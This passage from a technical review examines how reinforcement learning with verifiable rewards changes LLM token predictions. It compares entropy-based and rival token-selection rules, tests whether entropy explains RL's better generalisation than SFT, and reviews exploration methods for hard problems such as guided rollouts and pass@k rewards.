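On AIME 2024 responses, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, a GRPO model trained under tighter constraints. The researchers found the same pattern on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so the sparsity isn't limited to mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning changed the model at many more positions.

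Meng and colleagues tested whether these sparse changes matter by swapping tokens between the base model and the trained model. In one test, the base model generates the response, but the trained model supplies the next token wherever the two models diverge by more than a set amount. In the other, the roles are reversed. The researchers varied the number of swaps to find how many were needed for accuracy to reach the level of the model supplying the swapped tokens. The counts below exclude swaps that didn't change the token.

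| Trained model and test | Trained model's tokens put into base text | Accuracy | Base model's tokens put into trained text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 3.86% (38 tokens) | 8.23 → over 25 | 5% (29 tokens) | 25.52 → under 8.3 |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 1.53% (13 tokens) | 5.3 → over 14 | 4.73% (31 tokens) | 12.71 → under 4 |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 7.8% (280 tokens) | 8.23 → over 44 | 10.1% (173 tokens) | 44.8 → under 8.5 |
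| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 6.47% (230 tokens) | 5 → over 33 | 9.89% (181 tokens) | 32 → under 4.5 |

Replacing about one in thirteen of the base model's tokens with the DAPO model's raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 44%, matching the DAPO model. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single token accounted for the change. The base model's tokens substituted into the trained model's output were mostly sensible continuations, but they still led to worse answers.

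Swaps matter at divergent positions partly by construction, since a swap where the models agree would usually insert the same token. The informative result is how few swapped tokens are enough to make a difference. The test also uses positions selected by how much training changed them, which nobody can know before training, so it can't be used to decide which tokens a mask should keep.

Entropy would have found only some of the positions that training changed. The positions that training did not change were mostly ones where the base model was confident, as the forking-token account predicts. SimpleRL mainly changed predictions at high-entropy positions, but DAPO also changed many predictions about which the base model had been confident. A comparison of two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B linked these low-entropy changes to clip-higher. With the upper bound at 1.28, more of the changed positions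 had low entropy in the base model than with the bound at 1.2.

Wang and colleagues also trained with clip-higher, and found that entropy changed mostly at positions where it was already high. Both findings can be true, because a prediction can change greatly while its entropy stays the same, and tracking only entropy would miss that change. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.97 and 0.03 to 0.03 and 0.97, the entropy is 0.13 nats before and after, but the divergence between the two predictions is 0.56, close to the maximum.

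However, training mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible under the base model. At the changed positions, the DAPO model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, and it had a probability below 0.01 in the base model only about 5% of the time. Whether a token becomes more or less likely may also matter more than the size of the change, as *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues. Neither entropy nor Jensen–Shannon divergence measures that direction.

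The changes also tend to come early in a response. Meng and colleagues found the highest average divergence near the start and a smaller rise at the end. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the difference between base and trained models peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards. Starting the base model's response with a suitable opening gave the same accuracy on MATH-500 as training it with standard reinforcement learning.

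But training on the opening tokens alone may not be enough. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, a model trained on only the first 20% of each response hardly learned anything, and its responses soon became very short. Training on the last 20% worked better, though still much worse than full-token training. So we can't choose which tokens to train on just by finding the positions that training changes. All positions share the same weights, so training on tokens late in a response can change how the model begins the next one.

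### Entropy as an upper limit

He and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to look at uncertain tokens. Suppose the model is about to write a token, and someone reveals whether the finished answer will be correct. The more this news would change the odds of each candidate, the more the choice matters for the reward. In terms of information theory,

I(token; reward) ≤ H

The left side is the average amount of information the token and the reward share, given the text so far, and H is the entropy at the token's position. If only two tokens are possible there, with probabilities 0.97 and 0.03, the shared information is at most 0.13 nats.

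High entropy doesn't guarantee that a choice matters. A model may be equally likely to write "so" or "therefore", which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though the answer would be the same either way. The limit is also an average over everything the model might write, so an unlikely token can add little to it and still be decisive when it appears. This fits the finding that training changes some confident predictions.

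To test the idea, He and colleagues split tokens into four groups, by whether their entropy was above or below average and whether the response succeeded, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one group at a time. For successful responses, training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy ones to reach the same average accuracy on AIME 2024, and the model's pass@32 was 12% lower. For failed responses, training on high-entropy tokens improved the model about 1.5 times as fast as training on low-entropy ones.

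The low-entropy tokens helped early in training, but their gains soon levelled off. This supports the learning claim within mathematics and shows that uncertain tokens helped more than confident ones, but it doesn't show how they compare with randomly selected tokens. The group-by-group tests used only AIME 2024, although the researchers also ran out-of-domain tests on the training method they built from the results.

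### Rival selection rules

If entropy is only a rough guide, another property might pick better tokens. Lv and colleagues, in *Which Tokens Matter?*, combine entropy with the surprisal of the token that the model actually wrote:

RSI = 1 − surprisal / H

RSI stands for relative surprisal index. A token's RSI is 0 when the token is as surprising as the average for its position, positive when it is less surprising, and negative when it is more surprising. At a position with probabilities 0.97 and 0.03, the likely token has an RSI of 0.77 and the unlikely one has an RSI of −25. For their 7B model, the researchers kept tokens with an RSI between −6 and 0.8. This rule keeps the likely token, which an entropy mask would normally drop, and removes the unlikely one. At a position with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rule would keep all three tokens.

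On AIME and AMC, the new rule scored 31.24 at 7B, against 29.88 for the entropy mask and 29.05 for GRPO. At 1.5B and 3B, the entropy mask scored slightly below GRPO, while the new rule beat it by two to three points. But the researchers used a different upper bound for each model size. With the 3B model's bound of 0.9, the new rule beat GRPO by only 0.08 points at 7B, compared with 0.83 for the entropy mask. They also used a single random seed, tested only contest mathematics, and reported no results for a random subset of tokens.

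A badly chosen mask can hurt performance. Keeping only tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 lowered the 7B model's score by 2.9 points.

*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens instead of entropy. A model might give two tokens a probability of 0.45 each and a third 0.10 at one position, then give one token 0.6 and forty others 0.01 each at another. The second position has higher entropy (2.15 nats against 0.95), but the first has a smaller gap (0 against 0.59). If the positions that matter are those where the model chooses between two real alternatives, the gap would identify them more directly than entropy.

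In *Beyond Entropy*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the 10% of tokens whose predictions are most unusual. They average the model's next-token probabilities at each position across all the responses to a question, then select the tokens whose predictions have the greatest Jensen–Shannon divergence from that average. About half of the selected tokens have low entropy, probably because the responses soon have different words at the same position, so a confident prediction of one word differs greatly from the average.

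This study's results show why beating full-token training is weak evidence that a selection rule works. On GSM8K, a 1.5B model scored 66.23 when trained on the most unusual 10% of tokens and 57.45 when trained on all of them. Training on the other 90% also beat full-token training, with a score of 60.62. In the main results, GRPO, the full-token baseline, scored 61.51 on GSM8K with a model of the same size, which suggests that the baseline score varies by several points.

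Meng and colleagues found something similar when they changed the weights of tokens during DAPO training. Giving more weight to tokens whose probabilities were changing most raised the average on three mathematics benchmarks from 42.48 to 45.05, and doing the opposite raised it to 44.92. Since opposite rules helped about equally, the improvement probably doesn't come from finding the right tokens.

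Feng and colleagues trained on mathematics and also tested the entropy mask out of distribution, using GPQA and MMLU-STEM, which contains exam questions in science and mathematics. On GPQA, the 7B model scored 31.57 before training, 30.54 after GRPO, 31.94 with the entropy mask and 33.84 with the researchers' own rule. The mask beat GRPO by about three of the 198 questions.

At 1.5B the order reversed, and GRPO scored 13.84 against 11.77 for the entropy mask. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, so the smaller models were probably often failing to give an answer in the required form. The study's main experiments didn't include a comparison run trained on a random 10% of tokens, so even the 7B gain can't be credited to the choice of tokens.

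## Do models that stay uncertain generalise better?

The researchers who designed the entropy mask, which selects the tokens a model learns from, also proposed an explanation for why reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT. They suggest that a model trained by reinforcement learning still finds several continuations reasonably likely at forks, so it can take another route when a problem looks unfamiliar. In their view, SFT removes that flexibility because it trains the model to give as much probability as possible to one prescribed token at every position, including forks.

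They offered this as a hypothesis, and their evidence covered only reinforcement learning. If it is right, RL-trained models that keep more entropy should perform better out of distribution, and SFT should worsen that performance to the extent that it lowers entropy.

### Cards and street directions

The hypothesis is meant to explain a result that Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) reported in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks whose rules they could change. In one, the card game GeneralPoints, the model must combine the values of four cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Given a king, a 6, a 5 and a 3, the model could answer 10 + 6 + 5 + 3 under the training rule, but under the test rule it needs an expression such as (13 − 5) × (6 − 3).

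The other task, V-IRL, is street navigation. The model learned to move with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". The prompt always stated the rule. Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw by training on black cards and testing on red ones, or training in New York and testing in other cities.

All runs began from a model that had already had some SFT. From there, one copy got more SFT and another got reinforcement learning with the same amount of compute. These are the out-of-distribution scores, in per cent:

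| What changed in the test | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Direction words, text only | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Direction words, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL improved results and SFT worsened them in every row. The tests changed the rules or appearance of a familiar task, which is a smaller shift than going from mathematics to programming. The main experiments also didn't measure entropy, so they show a difference between RL and SFT but give no evidence that entropy explains it.

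Much of the advantage in the card game also depended on practice with feedback. During RL, a checker identified what was wrong with the model's answer, and the model could then try again. RL raised the score on the changed card rule by 5.99 points with up to ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one round and the same compute.

Some SFT was also necessary. Without it, the base model produced rambling output and RL failed to improve the model. After too much SFT, however, the model kept applying the training rule, and RL could not restore its out-of-distribution performance.

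### Entropy and scores across 29 models

One direct test of the hypothesis is to train many models and see whether the more uncertain ones transfer better. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math-17K with many variants of GRPO. They tested the resulting models on mathematics, on LiveCodeBench and on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit. The last two are out of distribution because their domains differ from the training domain. The table gives Spearman correlations between entropy and score, which compare how the models rank on each. A correlation of −1 means that the more uncertain a model was, the lower it scored, without exception.

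| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (OOD) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IFEval (OOD) | +0.63 | −0.32 |
| AIME 2024 | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| MATH500 | +0.09 | +0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | +0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | +0.57 |

The more certain a model was after training on mathematics, the higher its average accuracy on programming, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. On three of the mathematics benchmarks, though, more uncertain models tended to solve more problems when given 64 attempts.

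The paper does not specify what each data point is, but its tables list 29 trained models, and ranking them by final entropy and by LiveCodeBench accuracy reproduces the correlation of −0.89. The correlation therefore compares separately trained models, not successive versions of one model.

The correlation could mislead for different reasons depending on whether it was measured within a single run or across separate models. Within a single run, entropy usually falls as training proceeds, and programming scores may rise over the same period for unrelated reasons. The two would then be negatively correlated whether or not entropy had any effect, so the correlation would neither support nor refute a causal link. Across separate models, the main problem is that their training settings differed, and a setting can affect entropy and programming scores independently.

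When Jin and colleagues raised the number of updates per batch from one to two to four, for example, final entropy fell from 0.118 to 0.023 to 0.018 nats, and LiveCodeBench accuracy rose from 7.85% to 10.66% to 12.37%. The extra updates may have improved programming simply because the model learned more from each batch. But that can't fully explain the correlation, which is still −0.85 among the eleven models that used one update per batch and differed only in their training questions.

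A smaller weakness is that the entropy figures come from the final training step, while the scores come from whichever version of the model did best on AIME 2025, which may be from earlier in the run.

### Changing the entropy on purpose

Some of the 29 models come from experiments that deliberately raised or lowered entropy, which makes them better evidence than the correlation alone. In the table below, the other trained models differ from the unmodified one in how they clip, regularise or select updates. "Adaptive bonus" means training rewards entropy directly, but only while entropy is below a target. Clip-Cov blocks updates on a few of the tokens that, in theory, reduce entropy the most. The models in the last two rows learn only from responses with above-average and below-average rewards respectively, which in practice means correct and wrong answers.

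| Training | Entropy | Mathematics | LiveCodeBench, average | LiveCodeBench, pass@64 | IFEval, average | IFEval, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 | 20.40 | 3.62 | 30.15 | 22.67 | 80.46 |
| GRPO, four updates | 0.018 | 44.99 | 12.37 | 34.56 | 29.83 | 70.38 |
| Looser upper clip (clip-higher) | 0.539 | 43.96 | 5.88 | 32.35 | 31.35 | 66.19 |
| Looser lower clip | 0.016 | 43.90 | 11.43 | 31.99 | 28.10 | 66.91 |
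| Tighter lower clip | 0.047 | 42.22 | 8.64 | 34.56 | 29.96 | 69.06 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 44.95 | 9.35 | 34.93 | 30.53 | 70.50 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.05 | 7.16 | 33.09 | 31.26 | 68.94 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.35 | 6.31 | 32.35 | 29.66 | 69.78 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 44.96 | 7.85 | 34.56 | 31.05 | 69.06 |
| Correct answers only | 0.015 | 42.30 | 10.92 | 33.46 | 28.17 | 71.58 |
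| Wrong answers only | 0.884 | 42.70 | 3.64 | 26.47 | 33.70 | 62.11 |

Plain GRPO with four updates cut entropy to a twentieth of its starting value, and the resulting model performed best on programming of all 29 models. Clip-higher kept entropy high and more than halved the LiveCodeBench score. Every intervention in the table that raised entropy above the plain GRPO level also lowered average programming accuracy.

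Differences in mathematical ability can't explain why the models with higher entropy scored lower on LiveCodeBench. Plain GRPO, training without clipping and Clip-Cov all averaged 45.0% on mathematics, to within 0.04 points. On LiveCodeBench, plain GRPO scored 12.37% with an entropy of 0.018 nats, training without clipping scored 9.35% with 0.067 nats, and Clip-Cov scored 7.85% with 0.209 nats.

The way Jin and colleagues sampled the programs may explain much of the gap. They used a temperature of 1.0 for all tests, so a model with high entropy often departed from its most likely token, and a single departure can break a program. Clip-higher lowered average accuracy by 6.5 points but pass@64 by only 2.2, so the model could still solve nearly as many of the problems, though much less reliably. Repeating the tests at a lower temperature would show how much of the gap comes from sampling rather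 than from what the models learned.

Entropy doesn't explain every difference either. One variant phased in learning from correct answers over successive epochs. It ended with an entropy of 0.052 and scored 6.93%, below Clip-Cov, whose entropy was four times as high.

The IFEval results support the hypothesis more, but they did not replicate in another model. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six ways, the correlation between entropy and average IFEval accuracy was −0.83, compared with +0.63 in the earlier model. The LiveCodeBench correlations were still negative, at −0.54 for average accuracy and −0.89 for pass@64. Six models is a very small sample, but these results do not support a general benefit from uncertainty.

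None of these runs used the entropy mask, so they don't contradict the original finding that masking improved a 32B model's programming score, but they make it harder to attribute that gain to higher average entropy. The models were also much smaller, and their responses were capped at 4,096 tokens, a fifth of the original limit.

### Does SFT make models too certain?

The SFT loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token in the example response. SFT doesn't necessarily remove uncertainty, even though this loss reaches zero only when p is 1. If the training data continue similar passages in different ways, the model can't give probability 1 to all of the continuations, so it minimises its average loss by matching how often each one occurs. It becomes certain everywhere only once it has memorised the individual responses.

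In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model EvoLM-4B on mathematics and compared it after 2 and 32 passes through the data. Average entropy fell from 0.184 to 0.024 nats. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose slightly, from 15.2% to 15.8%, but the success rate over several attempts fell from 30.5% to 27.0%. RL then improved the 32-pass model less than the 2-pass model, both in and out of distribution.

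This fits the hypothesis, but overtraining changed more than entropy. It also moved some of the model's weights very far from their original values, and RL then produced unusually large gradients but moved the weights less. Liu and colleagues partly reversed the damage by averaging the overtrained weights with the base model's and resetting selected neurons. This improved later RL and out-of-distribution results, but it restored the weights as well as the entropy, so we can't tell which of the two mattered.

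Aphale and Liu (2026) found in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that low entropy before RL does not always lead to a bad result. They fine-tuned two models on programming problems for different lengths of time, then trained each version with RL. They tested the models on 40 problems from the programming benchmark HumanEval+, so the results are in-distribution.

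| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 1.0 epochs | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 5.8 epochs | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 1.0 epochs | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 5.8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy before RL | 0.227 | 0.120 | 0.399 | 0.185 |
| Pass@1 before RL | 15.1% | 18.7% | 35.1% | 41.3% |
| Best pass@10 during RL | 80.6% | 48.1% | 86.1% | 88.8% |

Longer SFT halved the entropy of both models but hurt only Qwen, probably because Qwen succeeded less often. In a group of eight attempts with success rate p, the chance that all succeed or all fail is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, and such a group gives GRPO no learning signal. At a success rate of 8.3%, half of groups are like this. In one run, the success rate of the most heavily fine-tuned Qwen model fell to 2% during RL. If all problems were equally hard, about 85% of groups would give no signal at that rate, compared with under 2% at DeepSeek's success rate of 41%.

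The size of Qwen's loss is also uncertain. In a separate evaluation with 128 samples per problem, the two Qwen versions scored 59.7% and 55.3% after RL, a far smaller gap than between their best scores during training. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the first token of the response, so their figures provide little evidence about forks later in the response.

### SFT that preserves entropy

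If SFT generalises badly mainly because it reduces a model's uncertainty, SFT methods that preserve entropy should transfer better. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested this in *Learning While Staying Curious* (2026), using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 46,000 mathematics problems solved by DeepSeek-R1. They compared ordinary SFT with several variants, including their own, CurioSFT, and applied RL after most of them. They tested out-of-distribution performance on science questions (GPQA-Diamond and ARC-Challenge) and exam questions across many subjects (MMLU-Pro), but not on programming or agentic tasks.

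| SFT method | Entropy after SFT | OOD after SFT | OOD after RL | Mathematics after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 0.15 | 40.6 | 58.2 | 47.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.31 | 51.3 | 59.3 | 53.7 |
| SFT with entropy bonus | 0.36 | 50.4 | – | – |
| SFT with a penalty for drifting from the base model | 0.30 | 51.1 | – | – |
| GEM, which discourages overconfident predictions | 0.66 | 53.7 | 59.4 | 56.2 |
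| DFT, which reweights tokens by their probability | 0.29 | 53.0 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| PSFT, which limits how far each update moves the model | 0.32 | 51.5 | 61.1 | 56.8 |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 54.2 | 61.7 | 58.7 |

Some of these results support the claim that RL generalises better than SFT. RL alone and ordinary SFT alone did about equally well on mathematics (47.3% and 48.5%), but RL scored 6.9 points higher out of distribution. Entropy doesn't explain the gap, because ordinary SFT left the model with twice the base model's entropy, whereas the hypothesis predicts that SFT should lower it. Entropy did fall during the SFT stage, but three passes through the data were not enough to bring it down to the base model's level.

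Across the SFT methods, entropy and out-of-distribution scores are only loosely related. DFT had the lowest entropy and one of the best scores after SFT. GEM had by far the highest entropy, but after RL it scored only 0.1 points higher than ordinary SFT. CurioSFT, whose entropy was between those of DFT and GEM, had the best out-of-distribution scores both before and after RL.

These figures can't be compared with those from other studies. Jin and colleagues measured the entropy of the same base model as 0.366 nats, more than twice the 0.15 reported here, presumably because the two groups sampled responses and measured their entropy differently.

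CurioSFT's design suggests that where a model is uncertain matters more than how uncertain it is on average. An ordinary entropy bonus pushes every prediction towards equal probabilities for all tokens in the vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense. CurioSFT instead trains the model to imitate a slowly updated copy of itself with a raised temperature. If the copy's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 1.5 changes them to about 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. The ranking stays the same, and tokens that had almost no probability still have very little.

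The method also raises the temperature more where the model is already uncertain. The target increase in entropy is

Δ = 0.5 / (1 + e^(−2(H − 1.2)))

where H is the entropy at the position. For probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 the target increase is about 0.05 nats, and for 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it is about 0.21. When Wang, Gu and colleagues replaced this rule with a fixed temperature of 1.3, average entropy rose slightly, from 0.43 to 0.45, but the out-of-distribution average fell from 54.2% to 52.2%.

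They found something similar with the ordinary bonus. Applying it to every token lowered the out-of-distribution average from 51.3% to 50.4%, while applying it to only the 20% most uncertain tokens raised the average to 52.3%. This suggests that adding uncertainty at forks works better than adding it elsewhere, at least for exam-style questions. However, the gain over ordinary SFT is only one percentage point, and the comparison doesn't include applying the bonus to a random 20% of tokens.

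### The data as a rival explanation

SFT and RL usually use very different training data as well as different objectives. In RL the model may train on eight of its own responses to each question, both right and wrong, while in SFT it often trains on one correct response written by another model. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that this difference in data accounts for much of the difference in generalisation.

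In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DAPO mathematics questions and tested it on twelve general reasoning tasks, including GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and a test of action planning. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one response per question from the larger Qwen3-14B matched RL on mathematics but fell short on the other tasks. Fine-tuning on responses from the RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B narrowed the gap.

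Then they increased the amount of SFT data in stages. With about 39,000 correct responses, as many as RL had used, SFT came close to RL on general reasoning. When they added about 98,000 wrong responses, to match the total number RL had used, SFT matched RL. With the full amount of data, SFT on a mixture of 90% responses from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better than RL.

Hou and colleagues' explanation is that larger datasets contain more of the rare solution methods. They used a language model to label the methods in the responses and found 138, most of them uncommon. Models trained on more data used the uncommon methods more often on the general reasoning tasks and solved more questions with them. For models that process images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT? (2026)* also attributes the gap to training data, and proposes filtering the SFT data to close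 it.

The entropy hypothesis could still be partly right, since a model that has learned several methods for a problem should also be less certain which to try first. But the uncertainty would then be a by-product of knowing more methods, and raising entropy directly wouldn't teach the model new ones.

The result also doesn't show that SFT can replace RL. The best mixture came mostly from a model already trained with RL, so SFT was partly copying what that model had learned through RL. Answer format may also have exaggerated the original gap. After SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. It was probably failing to state its choice in the required form, which is a failure to generalise but little evidence of poor reasoning.

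### Entropy without useful variety

Average entropy can also rise without giving a model any new way to solve a problem, because it includes hesitation over mere wording and over options that lead to wrong answers. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose to count only the variety among correct responses, with a measure that they call effective entropy:

H_eff = −Σ r · P · ln P

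The sum runs over complete responses, P is the probability of a response, and r is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose one model gives half its probability to a single correct response and splits the other half evenly among four wrong ones. A second model splits half evenly among four correct responses and gives the other half to a single wrong one. Both have an ordinary entropy of 1.39 nats over complete responses, but the effective entropy is 0.35 nats for the first model and 1.04 for the second.

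Fu and colleagues acknowledge that effective entropy also mixes accuracy with diversity, so they measured diversity separately. Effective entropy tends to rise when a model simply becomes more accurate, and long correct responses count for more because each additional token makes a response less probable.

VEPO (unrelated to the method of that name for image questions) adds effective entropy to the GRPO objective. Both VEPO and an ordinary entropy bonus kept token entropy above the level of plain GRPO, but the ordinary bonus hardly improved accuracy. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7B model averaged 58.9% with GRPO, 59.2% with the ordinary bonus and 61.1% with VEPO.

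To count strategies directly, the researchers took 441 MATH500 problems that both the GRPO and VEPO models had solved at least eight times. They drew eight correct responses per problem from each model, removed the final answers and grouped the responses by mathematical approach, with an automatic method they had checked against human judgements. The GRPO model used 2.31 approaches per problem and the VEPO model 2.68. Because both models contributed the same number of correct responses, the difference can't come from accuracy alone. The count did not include the model trained with the ordinary bonus, and all the tests were in mathematics. A study of transfer would need a similar count on programming problems, to distinguish a model that can solve a problem in several ways from one that only varies its wording.

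## Does exploration on hard problems carry over?

The case for uncertain tokens rests on exploration as well as average entropy. A model that tries different approaches at these tokens should occasionally solve a problem it used to fail, and the method it learns might help it on other tasks. This works only if exploration produces correct answers to hard problems and what the model learns from them is useful elsewhere.

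### Why complete failure teaches nothing

Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and writes 16 rollouts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

In the other 98.4% of groups, every reward is 0, so every advantage is also 0. An entropy mask can't help, because it only selects which tokens' loss terms to keep, and each of those terms is multiplied by an advantage of 0.

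Groups in which every rollout fails are common only when the success rate is very low. *I-SDPO* (2026) puts the chance that all 16 rollouts fail at 18.5% for a success rate of 0.1 and 0.3% for a success rate of 0.3. At a success rate of 0.001, about one group in 63 would contain a success, on average. More rollouts per group would make a success more likely, but *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that no method of choosing problems can create a gradient where the success rate is exactly zero.

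*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training only on 190 MATH problems for which a 1.5B model's 512 rollouts had been either all right or all wrong. The advantages vanished, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model dominated the updates. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), versions of a model that failed every rollout on more problems also performed worse overall (r = −0.86). This is weak evidence that problems without a training signal caused the worse performance, since a weaker model fails more often anyway.

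Hard problems make up a large part of ordinary training sets. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half the problems in DAPO-Math-17K, given 32 attempts at each. Wang and colleagues trained on that dataset and discarded questions with no successes, so at each step their models learned only from problems they could already solve some of the time.

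### What gets hard problems solved

Qu and colleagues tested several ways of making a model explore. They collected 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed on all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts on average would still have an 88% chance of passing this filter, so some of the problems were probably very hard rather than impossible. They then trained the model on these problems with GRPO, sampling eight rollouts per problem.

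The researchers first added an entropy bonus and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Entropy rose out of control early in training, and the share of problems solved within eight attempts stayed close to that of plain GRPO. Loosening the upper clipping limit also raised entropy but did not make meaningfully more problems solvable.

Their explanation is that a rare success contains many tokens the model considered unlikely. One update makes the model less confident in its usual choices but is too small to teach it the successful solution. The model becomes more random, its next rollouts are worse, and the effect builds up. This agrees with the formula from Hao and colleagues, in which rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy.

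Next, Qu and colleagues added easier problems, which the model solved about 30% of the time, hoping it would learn skills it could combine on the hard ones. Progress on the hard set was faster at first but levelled off lower than when the model trained on hard problems alone. In a smaller test with two problems, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a closely related easy problem did less harm. They attribute this to ray interference, in which updates favour problems that already earn rewards and hold back progress on the others, because the model uses the same weights for every problem.

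The method that worked was to start some rollouts partway through a known solution. POPE, short for privileged on-policy exploration, works like this:

1. For each hard problem, the researchers take a human-written solution and find the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once. If no opening works, they use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
2. The prompt gives the model this opening and tells it to continue from there.
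3. The model trains on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the hard problems. It learns only from the tokens it writes itself, so it never imitates the human solution.

The table gives scores in per cent. The hard-set columns use the training problems themselves, without guidance, and HMMT is another mathematics competition.

| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
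|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7.42 | 48.13 | 29.06 | 52.99 |
| Hard | 13.55 | 32.89 | 49.58 | 31.04 | 63.79 |
| Hard, with guidance | 15.50 | 42.53 | 53.12 | 37.81 | 67.49 |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.22 | 23.81 | 57.19 | 37.19 | 62.81 |
| Hard + 256 easy, with guidance | 14.32 | 38.93 | 58.75 | 38.12 | 67.15 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.24 | 25.12 | 61.88 | 37.03 | 60.07 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy, with guidance | 13.98 | 36.42 | 62.01 | 40.45 | 70.38 |
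| SFT on full human solutions | 2.00 | 12.37 | 33.89 | 24.50 | 48.09 |

Plain GRPO raised pass@1 on the hard set from 0.57% to 13.55%, more than the argument about zero advantages might suggest. At the starting rate, at most about 12 of the 256 problems would produce a success on the first pass. A few successes were therefore enough to start learning. Guidance added only two points to pass@1 but almost ten to pass@16, so its main effect was to make more problems solvable at all.

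In the benchmark columns, which are more relevant to transfer, the easy problems helped more than the hard ones. Adding 1,000 easy problems to unguided training cut pass@1 on the hard set from 13.55% to 2.24% but raised AIME from 49.58% to 61.88%. Adding guidance then restored the hard-set score and left AIME almost unchanged. It also raised scores on HMMT, which is usually harder than AIME, by 3.4 points at pass@1 and 10.3 at pass@16. Learning to solve very hard problems therefore seems to carry over mainly to other hard problems. All these tests are in mathematics, so they can't show whether the benefit extends to programming or other fields.

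Qu and colleagues also tested why practising with guidance helps the model solve problems without it. They think the model often goes back over earlier steps, and so learns to succeed from positions it could reach by itself. When they told the model not to repeat or refer to the given opening, it did better on guided problems and worse on unguided ones, as this explanation predicts. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) develops the same basic approach by adjusting the length of the opening during training to keep each problem usefully difficult.

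### Rewarding one success among several attempts

Changing the reward can also encourage exploration. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) reward a set of k responses if at least one is correct. A wrong response then brings little penalty if the set also contains a correct one, so the model has less reason to repeat its safest approach.

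In practice the model writes N responses, and the algorithm calculates the average over every possible set of k. If W responses are wrong, the mean reward of a set is

M = 1 − C(W, k) / C(N, k)

and with S = √(M(1 − M)), the advantages are

A(correct) = (1 − M) / S

A(wrong) = (1 − M − C(W − 1, k − 1) / C(N − 1, k − 1)) / S

For 32 responses and k = 8, these formulas give the following advantages.

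| Correct responses | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Pass@8, correct | Pass@8, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +5.57 | −0.18 | +1.73 | −0.06 |
| 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 28 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0 | 0 |

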